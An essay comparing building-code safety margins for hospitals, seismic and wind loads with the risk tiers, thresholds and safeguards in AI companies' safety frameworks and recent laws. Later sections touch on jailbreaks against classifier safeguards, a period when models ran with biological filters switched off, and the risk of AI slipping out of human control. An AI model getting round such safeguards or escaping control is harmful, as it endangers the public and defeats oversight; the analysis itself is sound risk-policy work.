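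Haselton and colleagues got much shorter closures by strengthening the machines that had kept the tower shut, and by assuming that the owner had arranged financing, an engineer and a contractor in advance. They kept the importance factor of 1.5 for this tower because it helped to prevent damage from concentrating in a few storeys. They say some other types of structure don't need it.

The details deserve some caution because the researchers worked for a company that sells the kind of analysis they used, and they describe this one as a quick, automated version. ASCE 7 also requires evidence that a hospital's essential equipment would still work after the design earthquake, which may make a real hospital more reliable than a tower with stronger anchorage alone.

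Cook, Liel and Safiey (2024), in *Functional Recovery in Modern Reinforced Concrete Buildings*, reached similar conclusions from 60 concrete designs. Buildings that met only the ordinary life-safety rules could take more than a year to regain their function after a design-level earthquake. Extra strength and stiffness made it much less likely that structural damage would lead inspectors to declare a building unsafe, but a high confidence of rapid recovery also required better rules for non-structural parts. (Cook worked on both studies, so they aren't fully independent.)

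Extra strength and stiffness can make some of these problems worse. A stiffer building moves less, but the Applied Technology Council notes that it also shakes harder, which can damage equipment sensitive to acceleration. Strengthening only the frame may therefore reduce damage to the walls but increase damage to the equipment.

On this evidence, the importance factor for earthquakes mainly makes a building's frame stronger, so that it is perhaps half as likely to collapse and more likely to pass inspection afterwards. Whether a hospital can admit patients the next day depends more on the separate requirements for equipment, water and power. FEMA makes a similar distinction in its recommendations. It would consider a higher importance factor for buildings whose collapse could endanger people off the site, such as plants that handle explosives or hazardous materials. For many other category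 IV buildings, it says the real aim is to keep them functioning, and suggests that code writers could set a different collapse target as well.

### Mistakes in design and construction

The collapse simulations assume that designers and builders did their jobs properly. The models have the structural detailing that ASCE 7 requires, and their foundations never fail. Calgaro and Gulvanessian's point that real failure rates depend mainly on human error therefore also applies to these results. A hospital with a serious construction defect may be far more likely to collapse than the simulated version.

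A larger importance factor protects against some mistakes. If a builder's mistake removes a fifth of the strength of a frame designed for 1.5 times the ordinary force, the frame is still 20 per cent stronger than an ordinary frame built correctly. But if the builder leaves out the connections between a floor and its supports, making the columns stronger won't help much.

Mistakes of the second kind shrink the advantage of the higher class. Suppose that one building in 50 has a defect that would make it collapse in the maximum considered earthquake however strong its design, and that the others meet their targets exactly. The chance of collapse in that earthquake is then 11.8 per cent for ordinary buildings and 4.5 per cent for category IV buildings. A category IV building, such as a hospital, is therefore 2.7 times less likely to collapse than an ordinary one, instead of four times. Raising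 the importance factor further could never bring its chance of collapse below 2 per cent, but better inspection could.

Californian officials rely on this reasoning for some older hospitals. Tokas, who helped run the state's hospital programme, writes that the state lets these hospitals upgrade to a lower standard than the model code requires for critical facilities. He argues that plan review and continuous inspection make up for the difference, but gives no failure rates to support this.

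### A changing climate

The return period of a building's design wind can shrink after the building opens. Hintermaier and Lin, in *An Investigation of Climate Change Effects on Design Wind Speeds*, estimated this effect for American counties near the Atlantic and Gulf coasts. They compared simulated tropical cyclones in the climate of 1984–2015 with those in the climate projected for 2070–2100 under a high-emissions scenario.

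When the climate changes, a single return period no longer describes a building's risk. The researchers instead calculated the chance that at least one wind exceeds the design speed during the building's life:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₘ),

where p₁ to pₘ are the chances in each year from the first to the last. If the climate stayed the same, a category III building would have a 4 per cent chance of meeting such a wind in 70 years. In many places along the Gulf Coast, particularly in southern Florida, that chance rises above 40 per cent for a building that opens in 2030.

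The table gives the results for a category III building that opens in 2030, stands for 70 years and is designed without accounting for climate change.

| Standard the building would actually meet | All counties studied | Coastal counties |
|---|---|---|
| Category III, as intended | 47% | 13% |
| Category II | 26% | 33% |
| Category I | 17% | 24% |
| Below category I | 10% | 30% |

Category IV buildings perform little better. Over the same period, they miss their target in 51 per cent of all the counties and 84 per cent of the coastal ones.

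The drop is so large because the classes have similar design wind speeds. At Miami Beach, ASCE 7's design wind speed is 76 metres per second for category II buildings, such as offices, and 85 for category IV buildings, such as hospitals, a difference of 12 per cent. To keep the original lifetime risk for a building that stands from 2030 to 2100, designers would have to raise the design wind speed by almost 15 per cent on average in coastal counties. That increase can be at least as large as the difference between the two categories.

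However, the required increase is nearly the same for every category. A hospital could still withstand stronger winds than the office next door, but both would be less safe than the code intended.

These projections depend heavily on the emissions scenario, and Hintermaier and Lin advise caution about the results for individual counties. Their model gives design speeds for the recent climate that are on average 5 to 8 per cent lower than those in ASCE 7 at the coastal sites they compared, so they measured the changes against their own baseline. They found little effect more than about 300 kilometres inland.

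Code writers who want to correct for the change have to decide which risk to hold constant. If they keep the risk over the building's whole life at its original level, the average increase in design wind speed for coastal counties is 6 to 15 per cent, depending on when the building opens and how long it lasts. The building then exceeds the original yearly standard in its early decades and falls short of it in its last ones. To meet the yearly standard even in the building's worst year, the average increase has to be 11 to 25 per cent. Wind pressure grows with the square of wind speed, so a 25 per cent increase in speed means designing for 56 per cent more wind load.

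## Do today's AI risk limits demand more margin for worse harms?

Today's AI risk limits mostly don't demand more margin for worse harms. AI developers sort dangerous capabilities into tiers, much as building codes sort structures into classes, and a model in a higher tier usually needs stronger safeguards. But the leading frameworks don't set a lower tolerated probability for worse harms or give a formula for how much margin to add.

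A limit for a higher severity tier (a group of AI harms of similar size) could be stricter in three ways. It could lower the probability of harm that a developer may accept, as the Eurocodes do for concert halls. It could require stronger safeguards, such as better filters on what a model will answer. Or it could require the developer to act earlier, when the model is further below the dangerous level of capability.

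Requiring stronger safeguards doesn't necessarily mean tolerating a lower probability of harm. An office in Miami needs a stronger frame than one in Denver because the winds are stronger, but both are in the same risk category and have the same target reliability. Likewise, a more capable model may need stronger safeguards just to keep the risk at the same level.

### The safety margin in the EU's code

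The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers to things like public health, safety and security. Companies can sign a code of practice and use it to show that they comply.

Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a company identifies the systemic risks from its model, estimates the probability and severity of each, and decides whether they are acceptable. To decide, it normally defines tiers based on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The company also describes which safeguards each tier would call for and estimates when it will have a model in the next tier.

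When the company applies these tiers, it must include a safety margin. The margin has to "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and allow for uncertainty about whether the model's capabilities will improve after the tests, whether the tests brought out everything the model can do, and whether users will find ways around the safeguards.

Those are reasons to keep a margin regardless of how severe the harm would be. They correspond less to a building code's importance factor than to its partial factors, which allow for uncertain loads and strengths. Severity affects the margin only through the word "appropriate", which the glossary defines as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing the risk. A company could reasonably conclude that a danger to millions of people needs a wider margin than a danger to a hundred, but it could also use the same margin for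 both and argue that it is wide enough in each case.

Other parts of the code take severity into account more directly. Companies agree that the degree of scrutiny, and especially the detail of their documentation, should be proportionate to the risk. When they identify systemic risks, they consider whether the harm would spread quickly or be impossible to reverse. They may also express an estimate as a matrix of probability and damage; the code's example is "X-Y%" by "X-Y EUR damage". With actual numbers and a decision about which cells are acceptable, the matrix would be a limit graded by severity, like the ones for dams. The code leaves the numbers to each company, which can use words such as "moderate" and "critical" instead.

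The code requires each tier to be measurable, but a company can define a tier purely by capability, without saying how much risk it accepts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a comparison of developers' policies by an advocacy group, overstates this by describing the code as requiring "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk".

Before releasing a model, a company must give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for accepting the risks, including its safety margins. The office could therefore check whether the company keeps a wider margin for worse harms. The public usually can't, because companies only have to publish summaries, and only when publishing them helps to assess or reduce the risk.

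### Where American laws draw the line

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It later amended the act to follow California's law more closely.

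Neither law defines a higher class of harm above its threshold, so a disaster that kills 60 people and one that kills 60 million fall under the same definition. According to Anthropic's account of SB 53, the law requires developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic's framework for complying with the law has tiers, but the company chose to include them.

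Anthropic's main safety policy uses "catastrophic risk" more narrowly than California does, to mean the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. An accident that killed 60 people would exceed California's legal threshold but fall far short of the harms Anthropic describes.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set the bar this high so that the most severe risks get "attention commensurate with their magnitude".

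OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two tiers. A model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could introduce "unprecedented new pathways" to it. Both definitions refer to the same severe harm, so a model doesn't reach the Critical tier by endangering more people, though a new pathway may well lead to a larger disaster because nobody has prepared for it.

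OpenAI's required safeguards for High and Critical models differ mainly in timing. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), a news report, quotes the rule that High models need safeguards before deployment and Critical models also need them during development. In both tiers, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI gives no probability for either tier, so the phrase could mean a stricter limit for Critical models or the same limit for both.

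Severity matters more in deciding which dangers OpenAI tracks. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a tracked danger must be plausible, measurable, severe and novel, and that its effects must be immediate or irreversible. OpenAI leaves dangers that aren't severe enough to its other policies, but it doesn't add extra margin for those far above the severity threshold.

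In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Acting when a capability can't be ruled out, before it is proven, provides a kind of margin. But the width of that margin depends on how uncertain the tests are, not on how severe the harm would be. The less precise the tests, the further below the threshold a model will be when the company can no longer rule the capability out.

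METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published safety policies of twelve companies, including Google DeepMind. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that every policy in its original 2024 comparison used capability thresholds. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, links some of its thresholds to a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. It recommends roughly level 2 for a model that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research. Level 4 makes a model harder to steal, but the framework doesn't give a probability of catastrophe for either level.

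### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closer to a severity scale, with one threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons.

A model crosses the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one only if it can replace scarce experts. With its help, a well-funded team of recent PhDs could design and release a new agent, which would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote specifies weapons that could cause a disaster comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

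The thresholds differ in the attackers' skill and the weapon's novelty as well as in the scale of the harm. The lower threshold doesn't specify a death toll, and a known disease could conceivably kill as many people as a new one. Building codes, by contrast, put a hospital in a higher class than an office purely because the hospital's failure would matter more.

Anthropic's policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For non-novel weapons, the company plans to maintain what it calls ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers), access controls and measures against theft. For novel weapons, it plans to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses, and to advise governments on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by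 the research group GovAI, confirms that Anthropic commits to at least ASL-3 at both thresholds whatever its competitors do.

The recommendations for the industry go further. For novel weapons, even well-funded attackers should be unlikely to bypass the safeguards reliably or do catastrophic harm with a stolen model. This would probably require security at about RAND's level 4. Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations on its own, because the world might be less safe if one company paused while others kept developing AI quickly.

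At both thresholds, the recommended standard is a strong argument that attackers won't become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. Attackers are more capable at the higher threshold, so the safeguards have to be stronger, just as the frame of the office in Miami has to be. But the standard doesn't require a smaller increase in the probability of harm at the higher threshold.

| Rule or framework | Lower tier | Higher tier | Tolerated probability | Change in safeguards | Margin below the higher tier |
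|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Each company defines its own | Each company defines its own | Each company decides | Each company describes them in advance | "Appropriate" to the risk |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | None | No figure | – | – |
| OpenAI | High: amplifies existing pathways to severe harm | Critical: introduces new ones | No figure | Also needed during development | No figure |
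| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Help with chemical or biological weapons | Full automation of AI research | No figure | Stronger protection against theft | No figure |
| Anthropic, weapons | Non-novel weapons | Novel weapons | No figure; similar wording for both | Wider coverage; for the industry, resistance to stronger attackers | No figure |

The harms these definitions cover differ greatly in scale. COVID-19 killed at least 7 million people, 140,000 times SB 53's threshold of 50. The Canadian dam rule lowers the yearly limit in proportion to the number of deaths, so the limit would be 1 in 50,000 for 50 deaths and 1 in 7 billion for 7 million. The AI frameworks don't have to adopt that rule, and nobody could currently verify a probability as small as 1 in 7 billion. But it shows how much a limit graded by severity could vary over a range that the AI frameworks cover with one or two tiers.

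Anthropic's policy requires its largest increase in safeguards at a different threshold, for AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Crossing it would not directly harm anyone, but could make all the other dangers develop very quickly. The recommended safeguards cover malicious insiders, up to the chief executive, and attackers backed by leading states. Anthropic also recommends very high standards of evidence, because AI systems might by then produce much of the evidence about their own safety. It requires an outside review when a risk report covers models above this threshold and omits important information. Similarly, Denmark's top tier for its largest buildings adds a third-party check without increasing the loads.

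### What Anthropic found in 2026

Anthropic treats its recent models as having crossed the threshold for non-novel weapons but not the one for novel weapons. In June 2026, it called the finding on novel weapons "a much less clear judgment" for Claude Mythos 5 than for previous models, and thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

The company had rewritten the threshold in May. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The revision raised the capability needed to cross the threshold but lowered the harm needed. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the earlier version, describes weapons with the potential for damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19,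 whereas the current policy includes damage comparable to COVID-19's. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could give significant help, so the model might have crossed the old threshold, but only if that help extended to disasters much worse than COVID-19.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports the same two findings. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the earlier Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept it below the higher threshold. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, it asked biology experts to rate the model's help from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The median rating was 2. Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only people with considerable expertise could catch.

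On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Anthropic still found it difficult to say with full confidence whether the model had crossed the lower, non-novel threshold, and "conservatively" treated it as if it had.

Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic again decided that the model had not crossed the higher threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which participants had 16 hours to complete a scientific task with the model's help. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the work without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

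Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents regularly, agreed with the decision but asked what number would have changed it, and doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that most of Anthropic's conclusion depended on weaknesses that people noticed while testing the model. Such tests can be informative, but they don't provide a scale for measuring a margin, so nobody can calculate the distance between Mythos 5.2 and the novel-weapons threshold the way an engineer can calculate that a beam has 20 per cent more strength than it needs.

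Anthropic also handles doubt differently at the two thresholds. When it wasn't sure whether a model had crossed the lower one, it assumed the model had. It still concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher one, even though that judgement had become much less clear. If margins grew with severity, we would expect Anthropic to be quicker to assume that a model had crossed the higher threshold.

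### Margins that exist in practice

Anthropic applied extra safeguards despite the formal finding, so the finding makes less practical difference. It restricted Mythos 5's help with dual-use biology (research that could serve either medicine or weapons) and kept these restrictions for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 has the same expanded safeguards as Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for the general public. Wider coverage is also the main protection that the policy would require if a model crossed the higher threshold. Anthropic has therefore kept a margin below its more severe tier, although no rule required it to.

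The protection also depends on the user. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Mythos 5.2 is less restricted, and organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access.

Anthropic can narrow such a margin as easily as it widened it. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. If all the requests that Anthropic stopped blocking were harmless, the margin against misuse didn't shrink at all, so the 85 per cent figure doesn't measure how much protection was lost.

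For cyberattacks, Anthropic did the opposite, giving Opus 5.5 a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model past its safeguards, while it worked on reducing false positives. A classifier typically gives each request a score and blocks those above a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff widens the margin by stopping more attacks, but it also blocks more harmless requests, much as a wider margin in a building requires more steel. Anthropic attributes the wider margin to the model's capabilities and gives no figure for it.

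Until October 2024, Anthropic's policy specified a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous capability threshold. Suppose the buffer was in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, and that effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in an example in Anthropic's current policy. The buffer would then last about ten months. Anthropic replaced the buffer with more general requirements because the science of testing models was not mature enough to determine how large it should be. This problem would be worse for a buffer that varied with the severity of harm, because Anthropic would have to justify several sizes instead of one.

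Webull, a brokerage that republishes news, reports that Anthropic's August risk assessment rated the risks from both non-novel and novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about the novel ones. Because the two ratings are the same, they don't show whether the company tolerates a smaller probability for the worse harm. The assessment also disclosed one instance in which Anthropic had used models without the required biological safeguards. According to The Next Web's headline, this involved 133 million chats with contractors. Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps could exist elsewhere. In structural engineering this would be called a gross error, and a wider margin on the classifiers would not have helped while they were switched off.

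## Should margins on AI limits grow with the severity of the catastrophe?

Margins on AI limits should probably grow with the severity of the catastrophe, but lowering the tolerated probability is only one way to widen them, and it may not be the most useful way for the worst harms. The arguments for stricter limits are strong, but nobody can yet estimate AI risks well enough to tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-thousand chance, so a very low probability limit in a safety policy may do little to make anyone safer.

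### The case for stricter limits

The simplest argument for larger margins is based on expected loss. If two failures are equally likely and one would kill ten times as many people, preventing it saves ten times as many lives on average and justifies more effort. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use expected harm as the common measure for AI misuse in cyberattacks and biology. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, also define their tiers by expected harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) applies the idea to public decisions with the principle that the larger the possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people should act on it.

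Some AI harms might also be irreversible. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a researcher at Anthropic, sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. The cost-benefit analyses behind JCSS's reliability targets assume that owners repair or rebuild after a failure, which would not hold for such a loss. If a civilisation faces the same chance p every year of a disaster from which it can't recover, it lasts 1/p years on average, which is 10,000 years if p is 10⁻⁴ and a million years if p is 10⁻⁶.

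People also couldn't learn from such a disaster. American engineers strengthened their rules for hospitals after two hospitals failed in 1971, but nobody could revise the rules after an extinction. *Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a forum post that compares the failure probabilities tolerated in many fields, argues on these grounds that people should tolerate far less risk from AI than from a skyscraper. JCSS applies a milder version of this reasoning to structures and asks for higher reliability in parts that would collapse without warning. The argument is weaker for harms that build up gradually. Caputo and colleagues expect minor AI cyberattacks to come before major ones, because attackers will break into weak systems before well-defended ones. Incident reports would let people learn from the minor attacks.

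Finally, one failure could reach everyone at once. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals and 1,000 copies of an AI model each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing in a given year. Both groups average 0.1 failures a year, but the hospitals mostly fail separately, while a flaw shared by every copy of the model makes all 1,000 fail together about once in 10,000 years. Since the averages are equal, the shared flaw adds to the argument from expected loss only if 1,000 failures at once do more harm than 1,000 separate ones. Van Dantzig's point about floods suggests that they would, because wider damage leaves fewer resources for recovery.

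### Two ways to scale a limit

Suppose the limit for an AI accident that kills 100 people is 10⁻⁴ a year. This figure and the ones derived from it are illustrations, not proposals. One rule would keep the expected number of deaths constant, as the Canadian dam limit does. Another would copy the Eurocode's step from its middle class to its top class, which makes failure about 8.5 times less likely. The table applies that step once for a disaster that kills a million people and again for one that kills all eight billion.

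| Deaths | Limit with constant expected deaths | Expected deaths a year | Limit with a step of 8.5 per tier | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 12 |
| 8 billion | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² | 0.01 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 11,000 |

For human extinction, the two limits differ by a factor of about a million. The code-like limit is looser because each of its tiers covers a roughly ten-thousandfold range of deaths. If a new tier began at every tenfold increase in deaths, the same step between tiers would give limits of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ for a million deaths and 5 × 10⁻¹² for eight billion, close to those of the other rule. The limit therefore depends as much on the width of the tiers as on the size of the step.

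Both rules have odd consequences. Keeping expected deaths constant gives a limit of 10⁻¹¹ a year for a catastrophe that kills a billion people. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites an estimate of about 10⁻⁹ a year for a large asteroid impact, which could kill more than a billion, so the natural risk is already about a hundred times the limit. The code-like rule accepts over a million times as many expected deaths from extinction as from accidents that kill 100. Under the cost-benefit formula for a power-law tail, this rule would be the best choice only if k were about 0.3, which would mean that halving the risk took ten times as much margin.

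Current proposals for AI are far looser than either rule. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) discusses an example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that would allow each leading company to create an existential risk of up to 1 per cent a month. That adds up to about 11 per cent over a year, some 80,000 times the code-like limit. Some researchers think the actual danger is similar. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind sees at least a 10 per cent chance that AI could lead to human extinction, and calls that "ridiculously high".

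### Can anyone estimate the risk?

Structural engineers can measure resistance by breaking steel bars in a laboratory and estimate loads from decades of weather records. For AI misuse, the load would be the number and skill of the attackers and the resistance would be the strength of the safeguards, but nobody has measured distributions for either. Loss of control is no easier to quantify, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger.

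This helps to explain why companies set limits on capability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes these limits as a proxy for the likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, consider direct limits on risk more principled but harder to apply. Anterola and colleagues met this difficulty when they tried to derive a numerical limit for biological weapons and found too little evidence. Existing tests mostly measure what a model knows, and no agreed tests cover the later, practical stages of an attack, where the consequences could be greatest.

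Rough estimates can still settle some questions. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success, with and without AI. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add about $68 billion of harm a year. They compare this with $1 billion, loosely based on California's threshold for a single incident. They assumed most of their inputs, and their starting figure for worldwide cybercrime, $500 billion a year, could plausibly be from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

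Even at the low end of that range, and even if AI-assisted defence prevented all the extra harm from common attacks such as phishing, more than $3 billion a year of harm would remain. Public access therefore exceeds the $1 billion reference anywhere in the range. But the range spans a factor of ten, which is more than the factor of 8.5 between neighbouring tiers, so the estimate isn't precise enough to reliably tell which of two neighbouring tiers a model belongs in.

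*Big Bang, Low Bar* has a more general reply to the lack of data. People who manage risks often have only imprecise and disputed probabilities from experts, but they still have to decide, because doing nothing is also a choice. American engineers faced this when they added 50 per cent to the earthquake force that hospitals had to be designed to withstand, decades before anyone calculated what the addition achieved. The lack of data is a good objection to a precise formula, but a weaker objection to requiring more caution where the harm would be worse.

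### Which tier does a model belong in?

An architect knows before construction begins whether a building will be a hospital, but an AI developer has much less idea of what harm a model might do. Caputo and colleagues think the severity of a loss of control is especially hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) adds that companies often don't specify whether a threshold assumes novice or expert attackers, and that tests that leave out experts can underestimate the risk.

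Dam engineers handle a milder version of this problem by analyzing an assumed breach and updating a dam's class over time. Caputo and colleagues recommend similar methods for AI. Developers would use a set of representative scenarios where numbers aren't available, and would classify each system repeatedly, from before training until after release.

Companies also have a motive to choose a low tier, because a higher one brings costs and delays. Anterola and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom, in which one company's weak or unverifiable limits put pressure on the others. They compare two models from April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, on a simulated attack against a corporate network. GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as having High capability and added safeguards. The more capable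 Mythos Preview didn't trigger any requirement in Anthropic's policy, which had no threshold for cyberattacks, so any precautions were up to the company.

The choice of comparison can also make a risk look small. If a company compares each new model only with existing ones, the total risk can keep growing even if each release adds little. Ten releases that each add 10 per cent to the risk multiply it by 2.6. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls this a slippery slope and recommends comparing models with what people can do without AI.

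The best remedy for these incentives is for someone else to set the tiers. The building code assigns each building a category, and the owner may only choose a higher one. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* finds that government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk in nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals. The 166 experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set AI thresholds alone. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major jurisdiction has yet decided what failure rates are acceptable for high-risk AI. Companies have not specified acceptable rates either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI's framework 0 per cent for expressing its risk tolerance as a numerical probability and severity.

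A general-purpose model can also belong in several tiers at once. It might help one person with homework, another with a phishing email and a third with dangerous virology. A building with several uses takes the category of its most critical use, but applying that rule to AI would put nearly every advanced model in the top tier. Aircraft engineers avoid this problem by classifying failure conditions instead of whole aircraft, and AI developers could set a separate limit for each kind of harm.

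They could also set different conditions for different kinds of access. Anterola and colleagues assume that harm is proportional to exposure. On that assumption, the model that would add $68 billion of harm a year with public access would meet the $1 billion reference if access controls cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level with public access. They conclude that only internal use is clearly acceptable for the most advanced models. Access for trusted customers might also be acceptable if independent audits showed that the controls worked well enough.

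Separate limits still have to add up to an acceptable total. The AI Futures Project's example limit applies to each company, so five companies at the limit would together create a risk of about 5 per cent a month. Gan's scenario has a ceiling of about the same level, which guarantees only that the chance of catastrophe stays below 77 per cent over the 30 months that the scenario allows, although the simulated risk under Gan's preferred policies is much lower. Gan suggests that a budget for the total risk over the period would limit the chance of catastrophe more directly.

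### The cost of delay

Stricter limits take time to meet, and waiting costs lives if AI could have saved them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without it and 1,400 with it. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy if

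(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any x below 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, x would have to be below 33 per cent. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had earlier found that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

This argument is strongest against very small limits. Suppose that a successful superintelligence would end those 170,000 daily deaths. Lowering a one-off risk of extinction from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ saves nearly 800,000 lives on average, about as many as would be lost in a five-day delay. Lowering it further, to 10⁻¹², saves another 8,000, which justifies a delay of just over an hour. But lowering the risk from 10 per cent to 1 per cent saves 720 million lives, enough to justify a delay of more than eleven years. If the risk is anywhere near Nanda's estimate,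 the deaths during a delay are therefore a poor reason to reject a pause that would greatly reduce the risk.

The comparison also depends on whose lives count. Bostrom considers only people alive now. A reply that appears to be his, in the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, says he wouldn't argue this is the correct stance. Ord and colleagues think the loss of all future generations may be the worst part of a disaster that destroys the Earth. If future people mattered a hundred times as much in total as those alive today, the five days would become more than a year.

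*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also weighs extinction against the benefits of AI, and reaches a much lower figure than Bostrom. In its model, a planner acting in society's interest would accept a one-off risk of extinction only below 0.28 per cent, and would give up 87.5 per cent of the world's consumption every year to avoid a 10 per cent risk. Still, 0.28 per cent is about 2,000 times the code-like yearly limit for extinction, so anyone who favours that lower limit needs a further reason, such as greater concern for future people.

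Gan's model can be used to estimate how long it might take to meet stricter limits. In the main scenario, the most advanced AI would be about 57 times too dangerous without any protection. If a company devotes all its computing power to safety research, halving the danger takes about three months, so meeting the ceiling takes at least 17 months. At that rate, each further tenfold reduction would take nearly ten months, and moving from the code-like limit for extinction to the constant-deaths limit would take almost five years. These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements and assume that safety research never has diminishing returns.

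The scenario allows a delay of only 12 months, because a rival could catch up in about a year. A limit that stopped a careful developer for longer could let a less careful one take the lead. Gan calculates that a 12-month pause at the beginning would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, but a pause that began after about 13 months would increase it, because a dangerous model would remain in use during the pause.

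### Should more uncertainty mean a lower target?

JCSS's advice to accept a lower reliability target where loads or strengths are very uncertain seems wrong for AI. If the worst AI risks are also the most uncertain, developers who followed it would tolerate a higher probability of the worst disasters. Raman and colleagues instead recommend that AI limits include a margin of safety because the risks are uncertain, and suggest that regulators ban AI from some high-impact uses if the uncertainty is too large.

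One of their suggestions is to compare the limit with the upper end of an estimate's confidence interval. Suppose a model may raise novices' success rate at a dangerous task by no more than 10 percentage points, and a trial finds an increase of 6 points, with a confidence interval from 0 to 12. The model would fail because the upper end is above 10, even though the average is below it. A trial with four times as many people would halve the width of the interval. If the estimate stayed at 6, the interval would run from 3 to 9 and the model would pass. Under this rule, a developer who doesn't know much about a model has to keep further below the limit or do more research.

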